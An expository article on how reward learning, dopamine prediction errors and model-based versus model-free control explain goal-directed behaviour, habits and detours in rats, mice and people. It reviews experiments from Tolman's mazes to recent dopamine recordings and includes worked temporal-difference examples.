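# How reward learning produces goal-directed behaviour in animals, and how it compares with learned planning in artificial agents

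## What are reinforcement learning, goal-directed action and planning?

A hungry rat learns to run down a short alley to a box of food. If a barrier later blocks the alley, the rat often turns back and takes a route it has seldom used, without relearning the maze by trial and error. Psychologists have studied such behaviour since the 1920s because it is hard to explain as the repetition of rewarded movements, when the movement that brought the most reward no longer works. To switch routes in this way, the rat needs some knowledge of the maze's layout, and it also has to want the food.

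Reinforcement learning is learning from reward signals, rather than from instruction or demonstration. Computer scientists use the term for a family of algorithms, and neuroscientists use many of the same algorithms as theories of the brain. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, traces the link to work in the 1990s on dopamine neurons, whose firing seemed to reflect the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. It is less clear what such learning contributes when a rat takes a detour. It may only teach the rat which places are worth reaching, while an innate ability finds the route, or it may also produce the ability to find routes.

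### States, rewards and values

An agent, whether an animal or a program, is always in some state, meaning the parts of its situation that affect what happens next. For a rat in a maze, the state is mostly its location. Theorists usually assume that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state (the Markov assumption). The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto writes the policy as a function that gives each possible action in each state a probability, so a policy can be close to random at first and nearly fixed later.

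Reward is the signal that the brain, or the training procedure, treats as good. Food triggers this signal but is not itself the reward, and the same pellet may trigger a strong signal in a hungry rat and hardly any in a full one. In a program, the reward is a number that the designer assigns to certain events.

Agents usually have to act several times before any reward arrives, so the quantity to maximise is a sum over time, the discounted return:

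R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward that follows the first action, r₁ the reward that follows the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Jensen gives three readings of it. The first is that agents may care more about reward that comes soon. The second is that the world may have a fixed chance, 1 − γ, of ending or changing at each step, so the agent may never collect a distant reward. The third is purely technical, that discounting makes the estimates less noisy during learning. This fits with how researchers usually score trained agents, which is without discounting.

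The value of a state is the return that an agent can expect from there, given its policy, so the same state can have different values under different policies. Jensen simulates an agent on a grid with a goal worth +50 and a cliff worth -100. The squares along the cliff have low value for an agent that moves at random, even close to the goal, because it often falls off, but every square has a high value for an agent that follows the best policy. The value of an action is the return that the agent can expect from taking it now and following the policy afterwards.

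### A maze with three paths

A small maze can illustrate these terms. Three paths lead from the start to the food. Path 1 takes 3 steps, path 2 takes 5 and path 3 takes 8. Paths 1 and 2 start separately but meet one step before the food, so they share their last step. Path 3 reaches the food through a separate entry. The reward is 1 on reaching the food and 0 everywhere else, and the discount factor is 0.9. The first action's reward is not discounted, so food reached on the third step has a discounted value of 0.9², or 0.81.

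| Path | Steps to food | Value at the start, all paths open | Value at the start, shared last step blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.9⁴ = 0.66 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.9⁷ = 0.48 | 0.48 |

Working backwards from the food gives the same numbers. The junction is one step away and has a value of 1, the square before it on path 1 has a value of 0.9, and the start has a value of 0.81. The value of each state is the reward for the next step plus 0.9 times the value of the state that follows. Many learning algorithms rely on this relation because it lets an agent use its estimate for one state to improve its estimate for the state before it.

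Suppose a barrier now blocks the last step, which paths 1 and 2 share. A rat that has only a ranking of the three paths will give up on path 1 and try path 2, which ends at the same barrier. Only a rat that knows where paths 1 and 2 join has a reason to skip path 2 and take path 3, the longest. This is why the maze, a simplified form of the one in the original detour experiment, has two paths that a single barrier can block. A single run down path 3 would still be weak evidence that the rat knows where the paths join, because a rat that gave up on path 1 and then chose at random between the other two would take path 3 half the time.

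### Model-free learning, model-based control and planning

In model-free learning, an agent learns values, or a policy, directly from the rewards it experiences. The result amounts to a set of instructions of the form "in this state, take that action". The agent can act quickly because it only has to look up a stored number, but it needs a great deal of experience beforehand and adapts poorly when the world changes. In the maze, such an agent would store the values 0.81, 0.66 and 0.48 for its three possible first moves, with no record of where they came from.

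Model-based control relies on a world model, which is knowledge of which state follows which action (the transition model) and of where the rewards are. The agent uses this model to work out the consequences of its options when it has to choose. In Jensen's simulations, a model-based agent needed fewer attempts than a model-free one to learn a good path past the cliff, but far more computing time for each attempt. The amount of computation can grow very fast as the agent looks further ahead. With three options at every step, looking eight steps ahead means considering 6,561 sequences. Practical systems therefore stop the search early and use stored values to estimate the reward beyond that point. Researchers have proposed that humans combine search and stored values in the same way when they make a decision, and call this "plan-until-habit".

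Planning is narrower than model-based control. An agent plans when it forms possible sequences of future actions and chooses by evaluating their predicted consequences. An agent can use a world model without planning in this sense. One of Jensen's agents learns state values by trial and error and then uses a model that predicts only one step ahead. At the start of the maze, it would predict that its three moves lead to squares with values of 0.9, 0.73 and 0.53, and it would pick the first. It never considers a sequence of two actions. If a planning agent had already learned of the barrier, it would simulate path 1 up to the closed step, do the same for path 2, and choose path 3 before moving. Much of the literature treats planning and model-based control as the same thing. For example, *Hierarchical Action Control* (Balleine and Dezfouli, 2019) describes model-based reinforcement learning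 as a planning process that searches a tree of future states.

The term "model-free" is easily misread because it describes how an agent is trained, not what the trained agent computes. Model-free methods update the agent directly from experienced reward, without building or consulting a world model. If the agent is a table with one entry for each state and action, it can only look up those entries when it acts. A neural network has many layers of computation between its input and its choice of action, and sometimes a memory that carries over from one moment to the next. Training strengthens whatever led to reward, without specifying what those layers compute. If working out consequences inside the network earns more reward than reacting to the present state, model-free updates could in principle strengthen connections that work out consequences. Finding out whether a given network plans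 requires experiments on that network.

Verschure, Pennartz and Pezzulo (2014), in *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice*, draw on the study of brains to raise another doubt about the model-free label. They call a strict split between model-free and model-based decisions misleading, because the states themselves come from models of varying complexity. For example, a rat has to divide a maze into places before it can attach a value to any of them. This is a fair point about where an animal's states come from, but an animal could represent places very well and still never plan even two steps ahead.

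### Goal-directed action and habit

Psychologists were arguing about these matters long before the algorithms existed. Edward Thorndike's law of effect, set out in the early twentieth century, holds that when a reward follows an action, it strengthens the connection between the surrounding stimuli and that action, so the stimuli later trigger the action. The food only strengthens this connection, and the rat need not know that running leads to food. Edward Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley, thought this left out the most obvious fact about behaviour, that animals pursue goals. In his purposive behaviourism, presented in a 1932 book, rats learn facts about their surroundings that they can use flexibly later, and they can do so without any reward ("latent learning"). By 1948 he was writing of a "cognitive map". Clark Hull and other defenders of stimulus-response theory found alternative explanations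 for many of his results. Critics also charged that Tolman had left his rat "buried in thought" in the maze. They had a point, because an animal that knows the maze still needs some way to choose a route and act on it.

Later researchers made Tolman's idea of purpose testable. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* credits the psychologists Dickinson and Balleine with the formal definition of goal-directed action, which has two conditions. The animal must know what its action causes, and the outcome must have value for it now. In *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, Balleine describes a separate test for each condition.

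For the causal condition, suppose that pressing a lever yields a pellet with some probability. The experimenter raises the probability of a pellet arriving without a press until the two probabilities are equal. Pressing now makes no difference, and an animal that understands this should stop. To test for current desire, the experimenter makes the food undesirable, for instance by pairing it with nausea, and then lets the animal press the lever again without delivering any food. The experimenter must withhold food at this stage because, as Balleine and Dezfouli note, even a heavily trained animal soon stops pressing if each press brings food it now dislikes, and that would show only that it can learn from new punishment.

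A habit is an action that a situation triggers, and it persists even when the animal no longer wants the outcome or the outcome no longer depends on the action. Habits follow Thorndike's law of effect, in which reward strengthens the connection between a situation and an action. According to *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, a set of lecture notes on the philosophy of behavioural science, the strength of this connection depends on past rewards, so present desires and beliefs about the outcome cannot alter it. An action can begin as goal-directed and become habitual. Early in training, a rat adjusts its lever pressing when the outcome changes, but after long practice it often does not. *Human and Rodent Homologies in Action Control* (Balleine and O'Doherty, 2009) reviews evidence from humans and rodents that two separate learning processes produce this difference.

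Calling an action a habit because it fails these tests is risky. Balleine and Dezfouli point out that the inference rests on finding no difference between two groups of animals, and that a confused or forgetful animal would also fail. An animal would fail too if it knew what the lever does and disliked the food but didn't connect the two.

The common pairing of goal-directed action with model-based control, and of habit with model-free learning, is a hypothesis. "Goal-directed" and "habitual" describe how behaviour responds to certain changes, while "model-based" and "model-free" describe algorithms, and more than one algorithm may pass a given behavioural test. Goal-directed action also does not require planning. A rat that presses a lever because it wants the pellet meets both conditions with a single action, so it has no sequence to plan. A detour mainly tests the causal condition. To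 find out whether the rat on path 3 is running for the food, an experimenter would have to spoil the food and see if the rat still runs.

Some definitions include conditions that these tests cannot establish. Verschure and colleagues, for example, require an agent to select and regulate its behaviour using internal representations of the outcomes it desires. Behaviour can make this likely, but confirming it requires looking inside the animal or the network.

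### Where a planner could come from

Reward learning could contribute to a planning agent in two ways. The more modest is to supply values to built-in planning, where evolution or a designer has already provided the search procedure. In some of the strongest chess and Go programs, for example, designers wrote the search, and the programs learned through training how good different positions are. A rat that worked this way would be born able to string steps together into routes, and would learn from reward that the box at the end is worth reaching. Without reward learning, it could still work out how to get from one place to another, but it would not have learned to prefer any place over another.

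The other possibility is learned planning, in which reward changes a network's connections over a great many trials until the network itself forms sequences of actions and evaluates their outcomes. Nobody programs in a search procedure, so before training there is no planner that could use learned values.

Latent learning shows that a rat can learn the layout of a maze before it finds any food there, but it does not show where the rat's ability to plan with that layout comes from. That ability could be inborn, or the rat could have learned it through earlier reward. It could also have both origins, since evolution might provide a memory that can run through sequences of places, and reward might teach the animal when to use it. The rat could take path 3 in any of these cases, so distinguishing them requires evidence about how its planning ability arose as well as which path it took.

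## What can animals do when a route closes or a reward changes?

Wolfgang Köhler, a German psychologist who studied chimpanzees on Tenerife in the 1910s, saw the detour as a mark of intelligence. He argued that people call an animal intelligent when something blocks the direct route to its food and it takes a roundabout one, but not when it simply walks straight there. In his experiments the animal could see the food, the obstacle and the way round, and the detour needed only everyday movements. He also tested a dog at a wire fence. When he threw food far over the fence, she turned and ran round to it at once, but when he dropped it just beyond the wire, she stayed and pushed at the fence with her nose. She had shown that she could get round the fence, but she could not stop heading for food that was so close.

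According to *Solving the detour problem in navigation* (Spiers and Gilbert, 2015), any detour requires an animal to detect the change, stop the action it was about to take, and select another. Detection includes telling which changes matter, since a bridge in a new colour is as surprising as a broken one but does not require a new route.

Most of the dispute about detours is over how animals choose a new path, because they can do so without knowing the layout. An animal that can see the food along another path can simply approach it. A sense of direction may even be enough. Edvardsen, Bicanski and Burgess (2019), in *Navigating with grid and place cells in cluttered environments*, simulated an agent that heads for its goal and veers away from nearby walls. The agent gets around a wall that slants across its path, because following the wall still brings it closer to the goal. A wall that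 is perpendicular to its path or forms a pocket can stop it, and it then needs a stored map to find a way out. A good test of layout knowledge therefore hides the food and makes the animal move away from it at first.

### Tolman and Honzik's detour

Tolman and Charles Honzik published the best-known detour experiment with rats in 1930. Their maze was laid out like the three-path example above, with a last stretch that paths 1 and 2 shared and path 3 bypassed. The rats practised until they preferred the shortest path that was open. They sometimes met a barrier on path 1 before it joined path 2, and learned to back out and take path 2. For the test, Tolman and Honzik put the barrier on the shared stretch. Most of the rats ran up path 1, met the barrier and backed out. They then took path 3 without trying path 2, which Tolman and Honzik called "insight".

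The early barrier makes the result more convincing. A rat that always turned the same way after backing out of path 1, or that simply went to its next preferred path, would have taken path 2 in both cases. The rats' choice instead depended on where the barrier stood. Spiers and Gilbert mention another possibility, that an animal recalls a single recent trip and repeats it. Such a memory could guide a rat along path 3 once it had set off, but would not explain why it passed over path 2.

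To skip path 2, the rat has to have connected its memories of the two paths. *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* (Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues, 2011) describes two ways an animal may store them. If it stores each route as a separate chain of places and actions, it can infer nothing about path 2 from a barrier on path 1. If it merges the routes into one network of places and connections (a topological map), the closed stretch is part of both, so the rat can infer that path 2 is blocked too. A topological map without distances or angles is enough for this detour, but not for a shortcut across ground the animal has never crossed.

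The experiment does not show how the rats used this knowledge. They might have compared whole routes before moving, or learned at the barrier that the junction was now a bad place to go and avoided both paths that led there. If a rat could see the open path or the food, it might not have needed to do either. Researchers can now distinguish such explanations more directly by using mazes with many movable barriers to compare the choices of rats and people with those of different algorithms.

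### Learning a maze without food

Hugh Blodgett, a student of Tolman's, had already tested whether rats need food to learn a layout. In an experiment published in 1929, he ran hungry rats once a day through a maze of six units and counted how often they entered blind alleys. One group found food at the end every day. Until the seventh day, a second group found no food there and ate in the home cage about two hours after each run. A third group first found food in the maze on day three. The rats in these two groups made little visible progress while the end box was empty, but their errors dropped sharply after their first meal there.

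Tolman and Honzik repeated this with larger groups and a 14-unit maze, and introduced food on day 11. A textbook figure based on their data, Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, shows that by day 12 these rats did as well as rats that had found food every day.

If reward only strengthens the movements that lead up to it, a single meal should not have been enough to teach the rats to avoid the blind alleys. They were still entering many of them on day 11, so the food would have strengthened some wrong turns along with the right ones. More likely, the rats already knew many of the dead ends but had lacked a reason to avoid them.

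The early runs may not have been free of reward. A rat at the end of the maze soon left it for its home cage, and this may have been enough to teach the correct turns slowly. Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt, at the University of Iowa, addressed this problem with a Y-shaped maze that had water at the end of the right arm and food at the end of the left. The rats were neither hungry nor thirsty during training. After each run, whichever arm they had taken, they went into a cage with other rats. They made four runs a day for seven days, two to each side. Spence and Lippitt then made half of them hungry and the other half thirsty. On the first trial, the hungry rats mostly went left and the thirsty rats mostly went right. Company was the same reward on both sides, so it could not have taught them these opposite preferences.

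In these experiments, food gives the rat a reason to use a layout it learned without food, as the more modest account of reward learning requires. The Y-maze offers only one choice, though, so the rat does not have to put together a sequence of actions to choose the correct arm.

### The sunburst maze

Tolman then made a stronger claim, that rats can work out a shortcut they have never taken. Some anecdotes supported this. The psychologist Karl Lashley, for example, had seen rats climb out of the alley of his maze and run directly to the food box. To test the claim, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946), in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, trained 56 female rats to cross a round table, enter a walled alley on the far side, and then turn left, right and right again to reach food. The only light in the room was a five-watt lamp just behind the food. Each rat ran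 the full route five times.

On the test day a block closed the alley, and 18 straight paths fanned out from the table, ten degrees apart. Path 6 ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. Three rats made no choice within six minutes. Nineteen of the other 53 (36%) ran to the end of path 6. If the rats had spread evenly over the 12 full-length paths, four or five would have chosen it. Path 1, at the edge of the fan, was the next most popular, with nine rats. Tolman and colleagues concluded that the rats had learned where the food was, independently of the route to it.

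Some features of the procedure make this result hard to interpret. The six leftmost paths were short because the room was too small, and when a rat chose one of them, Tolman and colleagues recorded its next choice instead. The rats also explored before committing to a path, and took almost three and a half minutes on average. They had recently finished 18 days of daily trials in another maze, so earlier reward could have contributed to whatever skill they showed.

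An obvious objection is that the rats simply ran towards the lamp. Tolman and colleagues answered that the rats had faced the lamp head-on during training, but on path 6 its light reached them at an angle of 50 degrees. If a similar view of the lamp had attracted them, many should have picked paths 5 and 7, where the angle was almost the same, but only five did. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* (Kim, 2022) describes a 1947 reply by Gentry, Brown and Kaplan, who had repeated the experiment. They argued that a rat with a map should also favour the neighbouring paths, since these lead nearly to the food and look just like path 6, so the low number of rats on them is a problem for Tolman's account too.

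Gentry and his colleagues used the same maze but made all 18 paths full length, and none of their rats took path 6. Tolman's team had predicted that more training would lead more rats to take the shortcut, so Gentry's team gave another group nine extra runs. None of those rats took path 6 either. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, later put 60 people through a virtual copy of the maze, 20 in each of three lighting conditions. The table shows the choices in four of these experiments, mostly from Kim's compilation. Paths 9 and 10 are on either side of the blocked alley.

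| Experiment | Took path 6, towards the food | Took path 9 or 10, beside the old route |
|---|---|---|
| Tolman and colleagues, rats | 36% | 9% |
| Gentry and colleagues, rats | 0% | 37.5% |
| Gentry and colleagues, rats with nine extra runs | 0% | 30% |
| Wilson and Wilson, people, no lamp | 5% | 35% |

Four of the 20 people with a virtual lamp above the goal took path 6, compared with one of the 20 without it. The difference is small, but more people in the lamp group also chose paths in the general direction of the goal. In the remaining group, the lamp moved to the other side before the test, and people's choices showed no clear pattern.

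*Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviews 13 published studies with 47 experiments, including Tolman's original. Animals or people took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of the experiments. In 32% they favoured paths next to the old route, and in 26% they had no preference. Some of the positive results are weak, such as one from a group of four blind rats. The lamp guided choices in only 6% of the experiments, so it does not readily explain the original result. Duvelle and Grieves found that the rats' strain and sex, the scoring and the shortened paths did not satisfactorily explain Tolman's result, either individually or in combination.

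The sunburst maze is therefore poor evidence that rats can infer new shortcuts. Other animals may be able to. Kim cites a 2020 study in which bats flew home along direct routes that seemed new to them, though the bats may have used a landmark the researchers did not know about. The failed replications cast much less doubt on the 1930 detour experiment, because every path in that maze was familiar and the rat only had to know which ones shared the closed stretch.

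### Going to a place or repeating a turn

Some rats that appear to head for the food may only be repeating a turn. The training route in the sunburst maze had one left turn and two right turns, and the food lay to the right. In 1967 Young and colleagues sealed a similar maze and lit it from within to remove outside visual cues. Their rats still preferred paths on the right, much as Tolman's had. The preference disappeared in another group, for which they had added a left turn to the training route to equalise left and right turns.

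A plus-shaped maze separates the two explanations more directly. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) reviews its history. For example, a rat always starts from the north arm and finds food in the west arm, which requires a right turn. The experimenter then starts it from the south arm. If the rat turns right again, it repeats the same movement and ends up in the east arm, whereas a left turn takes it back to where the food was.

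In two earlier versions of this maze, Tolman's group started rats from opposite arms throughout training. In one version the food stayed in the same place, and in the other it moved so that the same turn always led to it. The rats learned much faster when the food stayed in place, and Tolman's group concluded that learning a place is simpler for a rat than learning a turn. Other laboratories found the reverse in some conditions. After a decade of dispute, it was clear that rats can learn either a place or a turn, depending on factors like how much they are trained and what they can see around the maze. Heavily trained rats are more likely to repeat the turn.

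A rat that returns to the west arm may be approaching a landmark beside that arm, so its return does not prove that it has a map. Blodgett placed a single reflective disc outside his maze and moved it to the opposite side for the test. A rat that relied on the disc would then go to the wrong arm.

### Devaluing the food

None of these route tests shows that the animal runs because it currently wants the food. Psychologists have studied this mostly with levers, because a lever press is easy to count and leads to the food in one step. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson, at Cambridge, carried out the classic devaluation experiments in the early 1980s. In *Investigating habits*, Smith and Graybiel (2014) describe how the rats first learned to press for food, then learned to dislike it when injections of lithium chloride made them nauseous, and finally returned to the lever, which no longer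 delivered food. After moderate training, these rats pressed less than rats that still liked the food. Pressing had never brought them food they disliked, so they must have combined what they learned first, that the lever brought this food, with what they learned later, that the food was unpleasant.

A rat that has recently been ill might press less for any food. Adams and Dickinson controlled for this by using two kinds of food. The rats earned one kind by pressing and received the other whatever they did. Some rats then learned from illness to dislike the earned food, and others the free food, so both groups had been equally sick. The rats that disliked the earned food pressed less than the others.

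Another explanation is harder to rule out. The sight of the lever or the box may remind the rat of food and excite it, as a bell excites a dog that has learned to associate it with a meal. Smith and Graybiel note that this Pavlovian learning is also sensitive to devaluation. A rat that now finds the food disgusting might therefore press less because the box no longer excites it, even if it doesn't know that pressing the lever earns that food. Experimenters can address this by teaching the rat two actions that earn different foods in the same box, then devaluing one food. The box reminds the rat of both foods equally, so if the rat drops only the action that earned the devalued food, it must know which action brings which food.

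### Breaking the link between action and food

In the causal test, called contingency degradation, free rewards make pressing pointless. In a 1980 experiment, Lynn Hammond trained thirsty rats in sessions that he divided into one-second intervals. At first, the rats could get water only by pressing, with a 5% chance in each second that they pressed. Once they were pressing steadily, he added free water, with the same 5% chance in each second without a press. A press was still as likely to bring water as before, but the rats pressed much less. This is hard to explain if each reward just strengthens the action before it, because presses were still being rewarded.

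Free water could lower pressing in simpler ways, by quenching the rat's thirst or keeping it busy at the spout. The control again uses two actions with different rewards. A full stomach or lost time should reduce both actions equally, but when the experimenter gives one reward for free, rats mainly reduce the action that earns it. Pavlovian learning is a less likely explanation here than in devaluation, because it is generally insensitive to whether an action causes the outcome. This is a good reason to use both tests before calling an action goal-directed.

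### How much practice makes a habit?

The idea that long practice turns goal-directed actions into habits comes mainly from another of Adams's results. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less after the food lost its value, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as controls.

The reward schedule and the choice of actions also affect whether habits form. Smith and Graybiel describe how interval schedules, where a press earns food only after a varying time has passed, produce habits without long training. On a ratio schedule, which gives food after a certain number of presses, a rat that presses twice as fast earns twice as much. On an interval schedule it earns hardly any more, so it experiences a weaker link between how much it presses and how much food it gets. Long training can also fail to produce habits. In 2010 Kosaki and Dickinson reported that rats with two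 actions and two different foods remained sensitive to devaluation after extended training, while rats with only one action became insensitive.

The evidence from people is weaker still. In 2009 Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty trained people to press buttons for snacks, and then let them eat one snack until they no longer wanted it. Those who had practised for one day pressed less for that snack, but those who had practised for three days did not. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), Sanne de Wit and colleagues described five failed attempts to produce habits through longer training, including attempts to repeat the 2009 result. Four laboratories later ran a preregistered experiment together, published in 2022, and found no overall effect of the amount of training.

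This is weak evidence that people do not form habits, because a few days of pressing buttons is very little practice compared with years of driving the same way to work, and participants in an experiment may watch what they do more closely than usual. But practice has other effects that are easily mistaken for habit. Smith and Graybiel list faster, more uniform movements and fewer pauses at decision points, and warn that such measures do not show which strategy controls the behaviour. A well-practised person may press a button quickly and without hesitation, but stop as soon as the snack loses its appeal.

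## How does dopamine teach an animal what pays?

Dopamine is a chemical that some nerve cells release to alter the activity and connections of other cells. Many of these dopamine cells sit in the midbrain and send fibres to the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain that helps an animal select its actions. The dopamine cells fire in brief bursts when something unexpectedly good happens. According to the most influential theory, these bursts carry the reward prediction error, which is the reward received plus newly expected reward, minus the reward the animal had expected. An animal can use this error to correct its estimate of what a place or an action is worth.

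### How an error moves value backwards

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning in the 1980s. An agent that learns this way does not wait for the end of a run to revise its estimates. It compares each state with the one that follows, and the difference is the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

Here V is a stored value, r is the reward for the step and γ is the discount factor. The first two terms make up a fresh estimate of what the current state is worth, and the last term is the old estimate. The agent then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the fresh one:

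V(current state) ← V(current state) + αδ

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far it moves.

On path 1 of the example maze, the rat passes a middle square and the junction with path 2 before it reaches the food. Suppose all stored values begin at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5, with the discount factor still at 0.9. On the first run, the first two steps bring no reward and lead to states with a value of 0, so no values change. The last step brings a reward of 1, so the error is 1 and the junction's value rises to 0.5. On the second run, the step into the junction produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, which raises the middle square's value above 0. The start's value first rises on the third run.

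| | Start | Middle square | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| After run 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| After run 2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| After run 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| After many runs | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |

Meanwhile, the error at the food shrinks from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, because the junction's value becomes a better prediction of the food each time. The rat never has to remember a whole run, since each correction involves only two neighbouring states. But it learns only about the states it passes through. Three runs down path 1 leave the early part of path 2 with a value of 0. When a path closes, the old values remain until the rat has run into the barrier often enough to correct them.

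### The match with dopamine

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared this error with recordings from dopamine cells in macaque monkeys. When juice arrived without warning, most of the cells fired a burst. Once the monkeys had learned that a cue came before the juice, the cells fired at the cue, and the juice no longer changed their firing. If the juice did not follow the cue, firing dropped.

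The equation produces the same pattern. With a reward of 1 and no discounting, the error for unexpected juice is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After learning, the cue moves the monkey from a state with a value of 0 to one with a value of 1, so the error at the cue is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. The error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 when the juice arrives on schedule and 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 when it fails to arrive. The response to the cue persists after training because the monkey cannot predict when the next cue will come.

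*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) calls the resemblance between dopamine signals and reward prediction errors one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but notes that only 55 to 80% of the cells in the original recordings showed it. Later work found that dopamine cells with different targets differ in their activity. The resemblance is clearest in cells that run from the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain, to the nucleus accumbens, in the lower (ventral) striatum.

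The match between dopamine firing and an equation does not show that the firing causes learning. The best test of whether it does used blocking, an effect that Leon Kamin discovered in the 1960s. Suppose that a rat has learned that a tone precedes food, and the experimenter then switches on a lamp together with the tone. The lamp now precedes food every time, yet the rat learns little about it. A prediction-error theory explains this because the tone already predicts the food, so there is no error from which to learn about the lamp. Creating an artificial error when the food arrives should therefore make the rat learn about the lamp.

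Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested this in 2013 with optogenetics, which uses pulses of light to activate genetically altered nerve cells. When they activated rats' dopamine cells as the expected reward arrived, the rats learned about the second cue. Dudhabhate and Costa add that inhibiting dopamine cells had the opposite effect in other experiments, as a negative error should. This is strong evidence that dopamine bursts drive learning, but it doesn't show what the rats learn. A rat may go to the food tray because the lamp has gained value, or because the lamp now reminds it of that particular food.

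### From values to actions

An agent that has learned the values of states still needs a way to choose actions. In actor-critic algorithms, which Barto and Sutton also helped to develop, one part of the agent (the critic) learns the values of states, and another (the actor) holds a preference for each action in each state. The same error trains both. On the third run down path 1, for example, the error of 0.20 at the start raises the critic's value for the start and strengthens the actor's preference for entering path 1. If a step turns out worse than expected, the error is negative and the preference weakens.

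Neuroscientists have often placed the critic in the ventral striatum and the actor in the upper (dorsal) striatum, because dopamine reaches both. In a 2004 brain-imaging study, John O'Doherty and colleagues found error signals in the ventral striatum whether people chose between cues or only watched them, but in the dorsal striatum mainly when they chose. This actor-critic account is a more precise version of Thorndike's law of effect.

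The simplest version of the theory requires dopamine to signal the same prediction error throughout the striatum, and recordings now contradict this. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (Liebana, Laffere and colleagues, 2025) reports on mice that were followed for weeks as they learned to turn a wheel in response to a striped pattern on a screen. In the outer part of the dorsal striatum, dopamine responded first to the water reward and later to the pattern, as the theory predicts. In the inner part, it hardly responded to water even at the start of training, when water should have been most surprising.

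### Looking back from the reward

Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues challenged the temporal-difference account in 2022. A temporal-difference learner estimates how much reward will follow a cue. They proposed that animals instead look back from a reward to learn which events usually came before it. The two estimates can differ widely. If every pellet follows a click, but only one click in ten brings a pellet, the chance of a pellet after a click is 10%, while the chance that a click came before a pellet is 100%. Looking back also takes less effort, because an animal meets far more possible cues than rewards. In their model, a dopamine burst marks an event whose causes are worth learning.

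In one of their tests, mice received drops of sugar water at random times. As the mice come to expect sugar in this setting, each drop should produce a smaller prediction error, but the dopamine response grew with experience. A defender of prediction errors could answer that mice new to the apparatus also have to learn to notice each drop, and that faster detection might enlarge the response.

In 2025, Lechen Qian, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues replied more directly, using a version of the contingency test. Mice learned that a cue predicted water, and then received extra water between trials. When the extra water came without warning, the mice licked less at the cue and their dopamine response to it fell. When another cue announced the extra water, neither the licking nor the dopamine response changed. A mouse that learned by looking back from each reward to what came before it should have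 lost confidence in the original cue in both cases, because many rewards no longer followed that cue. Temporal-difference models reproduced the results, as long as they treated the wait between trials as a state with its own value.

The retrospective account has since gained new support. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that, across many conditions, mice learned more from each pairing of cue and reward when rewards were further apart, in proportion to the interval. Six pairings in an hour would therefore teach a mouse as much as sixty in an hour. The temporal-difference rule with a fixed learning rate implies that sixty would teach much more. The equation allows α to grow with the time between rewards, but theorists who made this change would have to explain why α grows in proportion to that time. The retrospective model explains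 the proportionality directly, which is currently the best argument for it.

Other timing results are less decisive. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* (2024) describes an experiment in which mice could earn rewards except during an 80-second tone. Dopamine changed sharply when the tone began and ended. The paper attributes this to the information the tone carries about reward. But a reward prediction error would also change at those moments, because expected reward falls when the tone begins and rises when it ends.

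### Errors about events and movements

In the original theory, dopamine signals only errors about value, so it should not respond to a mistaken prediction about something worthless. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, presented rats with neutral cues in pairs, A followed by B and C followed by D. Dopamine in the accumbens and the inner dorsal striatum rose at each cue. The response shrank with repetition, and it shrank faster for B and D, which other cues predicted. Novelty alone would not explain this difference, because the rats had met all four cues equally often. When Costa and colleagues reversed the order for another five rats, so that B and D came first, the accumbens response to B and D returned immediately.

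In a third group of six rats, the experimenters swapped the pairings, so that D followed A and B followed C, and the response returned again. B and D were equally familiar and neither led to anything, so the swap changed which event came next but not its value. This makes it difficult to defend the original theory by arguing that any new event is slightly rewarding and that a predicted event would therefore produce a smaller error.

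Such errors could help an animal build a world model because they concern which state follows which. Costa and colleagues then paired B with food. In the final test, rats searched for food more during A than during C, although food had never followed A, so they must have combined the link from A to B with the link from B to food. Rats with an inactivated orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, did not show this difference. The first-phase recordings cannot show that dopamine caused the rats to link A with B, but Dudhabhate and Costa cite a 2017 study by Melissa Sharpe and colleagues that found dopamine bursts both sufficient and necessary for learning such links. If so, dopamine contributes to the kind of latent learning that Blodgett's rats showed in their unrewarded runs.

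Dopamine in the tail (rear end) of the striatum appears to carry an action prediction error, which is the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted it. The calculation does not include the food the animal receives afterward. If a mouse turns left after a low sound half the time, a left turn produces an error of 0.5, and if it turns left 90% of the time, the error is only 0.1.

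Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to choose a left or right water port according to whether a burst of tones was mostly low or high. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when a mouse turned towards the side opposite the recorded hemisphere. This response shrank over training, and changes in the turn's speed or angle did not account for the decline. In the ventral striatum, the dopamine response to the sound grew over training. When white noise replaced the familiar sound, the same turn again evoked more dopamine in the tail, because the mouse had no history of turning that way after that noise. Making rewards larger or smaller than usual significantly changed the dopamine response in the ventral striatum but not in the tail.

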